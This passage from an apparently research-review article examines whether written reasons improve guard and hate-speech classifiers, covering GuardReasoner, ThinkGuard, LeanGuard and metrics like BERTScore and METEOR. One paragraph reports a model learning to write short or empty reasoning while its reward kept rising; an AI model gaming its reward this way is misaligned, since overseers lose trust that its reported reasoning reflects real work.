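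After this reinforcement learning, the model classified 82.0% of the hateful memes correctly, up from 79.2%. Most of the gains from this stage were statistically significant, though the main results come from a single training run. The reference explanations may have contributed, but the team reports no results for a reward without the similarity term. Training on labels and explanations, without reinforcement learning, reasoning or more detailed labels, gave 77.0%, compared with 78.0% for a related Qwen model trained only to classify. On Arabic memes, that classifier was right more often than the model trained with the reward (76.6% against 72.6%), although their macro-F1 scores were almost equal (0.594 and 0.597).

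The reward for reasoning length was added because, without it, the model learned to write shorter or even empty reasoning while its total reward kept rising. Its accuracy on hateful memes was still 81.2%, so it evidently needed little of the reasoning to choose its labels.

### Guard models that learn from written reasons

Developers of guard models have tried the same idea with much more data. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) took prompts and responses with safety labels from four existing collections. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, the response and the correct labels, and asked for the reasoning that leads to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps. They then trained a smaller Llama model to write such reasoning before its verdict.

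In a second round of training, Liu and colleagues looked for examples on which the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and taught it to prefer its correct outputs. They judged correctness by the label alone, so the model could be taught to prefer an output with the right label and a bad argument.

In describing its data, the paper lists instructions to GPT-4o, such as keeping the steps small and consistent with the conclusion, but mentions no human ratings. Across 13 benchmarks, the eight-billion-parameter version beat Meta's Llama Guard 3, a guard model of the same size, by an average of 20.84 F1 points, and GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning by 5.74. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning, because the models also differ in their training data.

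Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, made the missing comparison by training Llama Guard 3 on labels with critiques and, separately, on the labels alone. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model received examples with their correct labels from BeaverTails, a collection of labelled prompts and responses, and wrote critiques to justify those labels. Again, the description of the data mentions no human ratings. The table gives F1 in percent.

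| Benchmark | Labels alone | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |

The reported average rose from 72.3 to 74.8, which is the best evidence among these studies that written reasons can improve labels. The model gives its verdict before its critique, so the gain, if it is real, comes from what the model learned in training. Users who want only the verdict can stop the output there. Wen and colleagues give one figure per benchmark and don't report the variation between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

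### Removing only the reasoning

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, from June 2026, found no such gain. The experiment used GuardReasoner's training examples and one base model, a Llama with 1.24 billion parameters. One version was trained to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict, with everything else kept the same. Averaged over three tasks and three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it.

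The scores varied by up to 0.4 points between runs, so the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about one point. It is very unlikely to have missed a gain close to the 20.84 points in the comparison with Llama Guard 3. The published GuardReasoner model of the same size, which also had the second round of training, scored 82.05. With T5, an older and smaller model, adding the reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. The paper also presents LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that generates no text, which scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation.

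Two further measurements suggest that the reasoning guard's verdict is largely determined before it writes its reasoning. When the model wrote its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original for only 5.08% of inputs. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the verdict gave a confidence in "harmful" of about 0.67, both at that point and near the start of the reasoning.

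Neither measurement is decisive. A model may produce much the same argument each time, in which case its verdict would be stable even if it depended entirely on that argument. Replacing the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict would be a harder test. The averages could also be equal, at 0.67, because increases on some inputs offset decreases on others. The comparison of F1 scores doesn't depend on either measurement and is much stronger evidence.

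The results for ThinkGuard and LeanGuard may be compatible, because reasons may help a model mainly with material unlike its training data. ThinkGuard was trained on BeaverTails, and its results improved on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix but not on BeaverTails itself. GuardReasoner's training data includes parts of BeaverTails, ToxicChat, WildGuard and a fourth collection, Aegis, and six of the 13 tests in the LeanGuard experiment come from those same collections. *RSafe* (2025) describes a guard model built on a similar expectation, that reasoning would help with adversarial inputs and new categories of harm. Training with and without reasons on three of the four collections and testing on the fourth would test this directly.

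Nobody appears to have published a reply to the LeanGuard experiment. The closest work, *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, came out a month earlier and involved two of ThinkGuard's developers. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a model on GuardReasoner's written reasons, then gradually replaced them with six internal steps in which the model feeds its internal state back to itself instead of writing words. The resulting model scored 83.78 and took 342 milliseconds per query, while a version of GuardReasoner that writes out its reasons scored 83.77 and took 4,408 milliseconds.

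Sai and colleagues therefore agree in effect that a guard need not write reasons when it is in use, but they hold that reasons are valuable in training. Their results cannot establish this because they did not train a label-only model on the same data. The score fell to 80.92 when they removed all six internal steps, but the model had learned to rely on those steps. Removing them would probably have hurt it even if a model trained only on labels could have done equally well.

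### How a program compares two explanations

The references also serve as a standard for scoring other explanations. METEOR matches words in the new explanation to words in the reference, starting with identical words and then allowing matching stems ("running" and "run"), synonyms and listed paraphrases. The score rises with the share of words matched in each text.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced this matching with BERT's numerical representations of words in context. For every word in the new explanation, the program finds the most similar word in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Recall is the same average taken from the reference's side. The two combine as

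BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Zhang and colleagues illustrate BERTScore's advantage with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". METEOR scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second matches the reference in meaning. In tests on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore correlated better with human judgements than earlier measures.

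Explanations of a label can differ in meaning, whereas translations of a sentence should all mean the same thing. Suppose the reference for the post about garlic in the stairwell is "The post ties an unpleasant smell to a family's foreign origin." The table compares this reference with two other explanations, counting only identical words.

| New explanation | Its words found in the reference | Reference words it covers |
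|---|---|---|
| It mocks immigrants as dirty neighbours. | 0 of 6 | 0 of 11 |
| The post never ties an unpleasant smell to a family's foreign origin. | 11 of 12 | 11 of 11 |

The first explanation gives a valid reason for the label "hateful", and the second contradicts the reference. BERTScore would give the first some credit because "immigrants" and "foreign" are related, but the second would almost certainly still score higher. An explanation that gave another valid reason, for instance that the post blames one household for the whole building's smell, would also lose points for leaving out what the reference mentions.

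Raw BERTScores are also hard to read because unrelated sentences can score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues recommend subtracting the average score b of random pairs of sentences:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b).

If b were 0.5, a raw score of 0.75 would become 0.5, and a raw score of 0.6 would become 0.2. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to interpret but does not change which explanation ranks higher.

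### Learned style

A model trained on explanations by GPT-4o or o1 learns the larger model's writing habits as well as its reasons, and scoring it against more explanations by the same larger model gives credit for both. In the propaganda study, training raised BERTScore from 0.596 to 0.751 for English and from 0.507 to 0.706 for Arabic. Hasanain and colleagues illustrate the better match with the quotation about the half-billion-dollar bond. The reference and the trained model's explanation both begin "The paragraph is not propagandistic because it". The trained model's explanation then refers to a straightforward statement without manipulative language, and mentions neither the bond nor the speaker. The same sentence would fit most of the non-propagandistic items in the test set and probably score well on them.

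The later meme study offers a more systematic comparison. The table gives its results for hateful memes.

| Model | Correct labels | BERTScore | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained on the references | 71.3% | 0.595 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning | 74.1% | 0.470 | 0.072 |
| Kimi-VL, untrained on the references | 67.0% | 0.678 | 0.257 |
| Qwen, trained on labels and explanations | 77.0% | 0.77 | 0.48 |
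| Qwen, after reinforcement learning with the references | 82.0% | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Better labels account for part of the trained model's lead, because an explanation of the right label will usually be closer to the reference. But label accuracy cannot explain why GPT-4.1 scored below Kimi-VL, a much smaller model that got fewer labels right, or why step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1's labels more accurate but its explanations less similar to the references. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* suggests that reasoning moves explanations away from the references' concise style. It describes both measures as indicators of similarity, not of faithfulness or sound logic.

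On hateful memes, reinforcement learning that rewarded METEOR raised that score by 0.02 to 0.04 from each of three starting points, while BERTScore, which the reward did not include, stayed level or fell by 0.01. Better content should normally raise both scores, so this is another hint that the METEOR gains may not reflect better content. The evidence is weak because all the changes on hateful memes are small and both scores rose on the Arabic memes.

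Raters scored the first meme model's explanations higher than GPT-4o's reference explanations, although the two sets were not rated under the same conditions. If the model's explanations really were better, making them more like the references would have raised their BERTScore but made them worse.

Researchers could estimate how much of a score comes from style by scoring each explanation against the reference for a different meme with the same label. If a model scored 0.78 against the right references and 0.72 against the swapped ones, only 0.06 of the score would depend on the particular meme. They could also have a model from another company write references for 200 test memes. If a model's scores improved against GPT-4o's references but not against the other model's, the improvement would be mostly imitation of GPT-4o.

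### Accurate labels and true explanations

Even if a careful experiment found that reference explanations improve a model's labels, the explanations could still be partly false. An explanation might correctly name the group a meme attacks but invent a detail of the picture, and the smaller model could benefit from the name and ignore the detail. In the later meme study, adding human labels for the attacked group and the type of attack raised accuracy on hateful memes from 77.0% to 78.1%, while the similarity of the explanations to the references did not change. Reference explanations could help in the same way, by giving the model a more detailed label, written as a sentence.

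Researchers could test whether the truth of an explanation matters for training by inserting a false visual detail into every training explanation and retraining the model. If the model's labels were as accurate as before, label accuracy couldn't be used to check whether such details are true.

Explanations can also be useful when they don't change the labels. The propaganda model lost little accuracy when trained to explain its labels, and a reader who wants to know why it flagged a paragraph may find the explanation worth that loss. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* similarly argues that people can audit a guard model's written rationale even if it never changes a verdict. It proposes letting a small classifier choose the label and generating a rationale only when someone asks for one. This would take much less computation than writing reasons for every input, but the rationale would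 again be conditioned on the label, even when the classifier's label was wrong.
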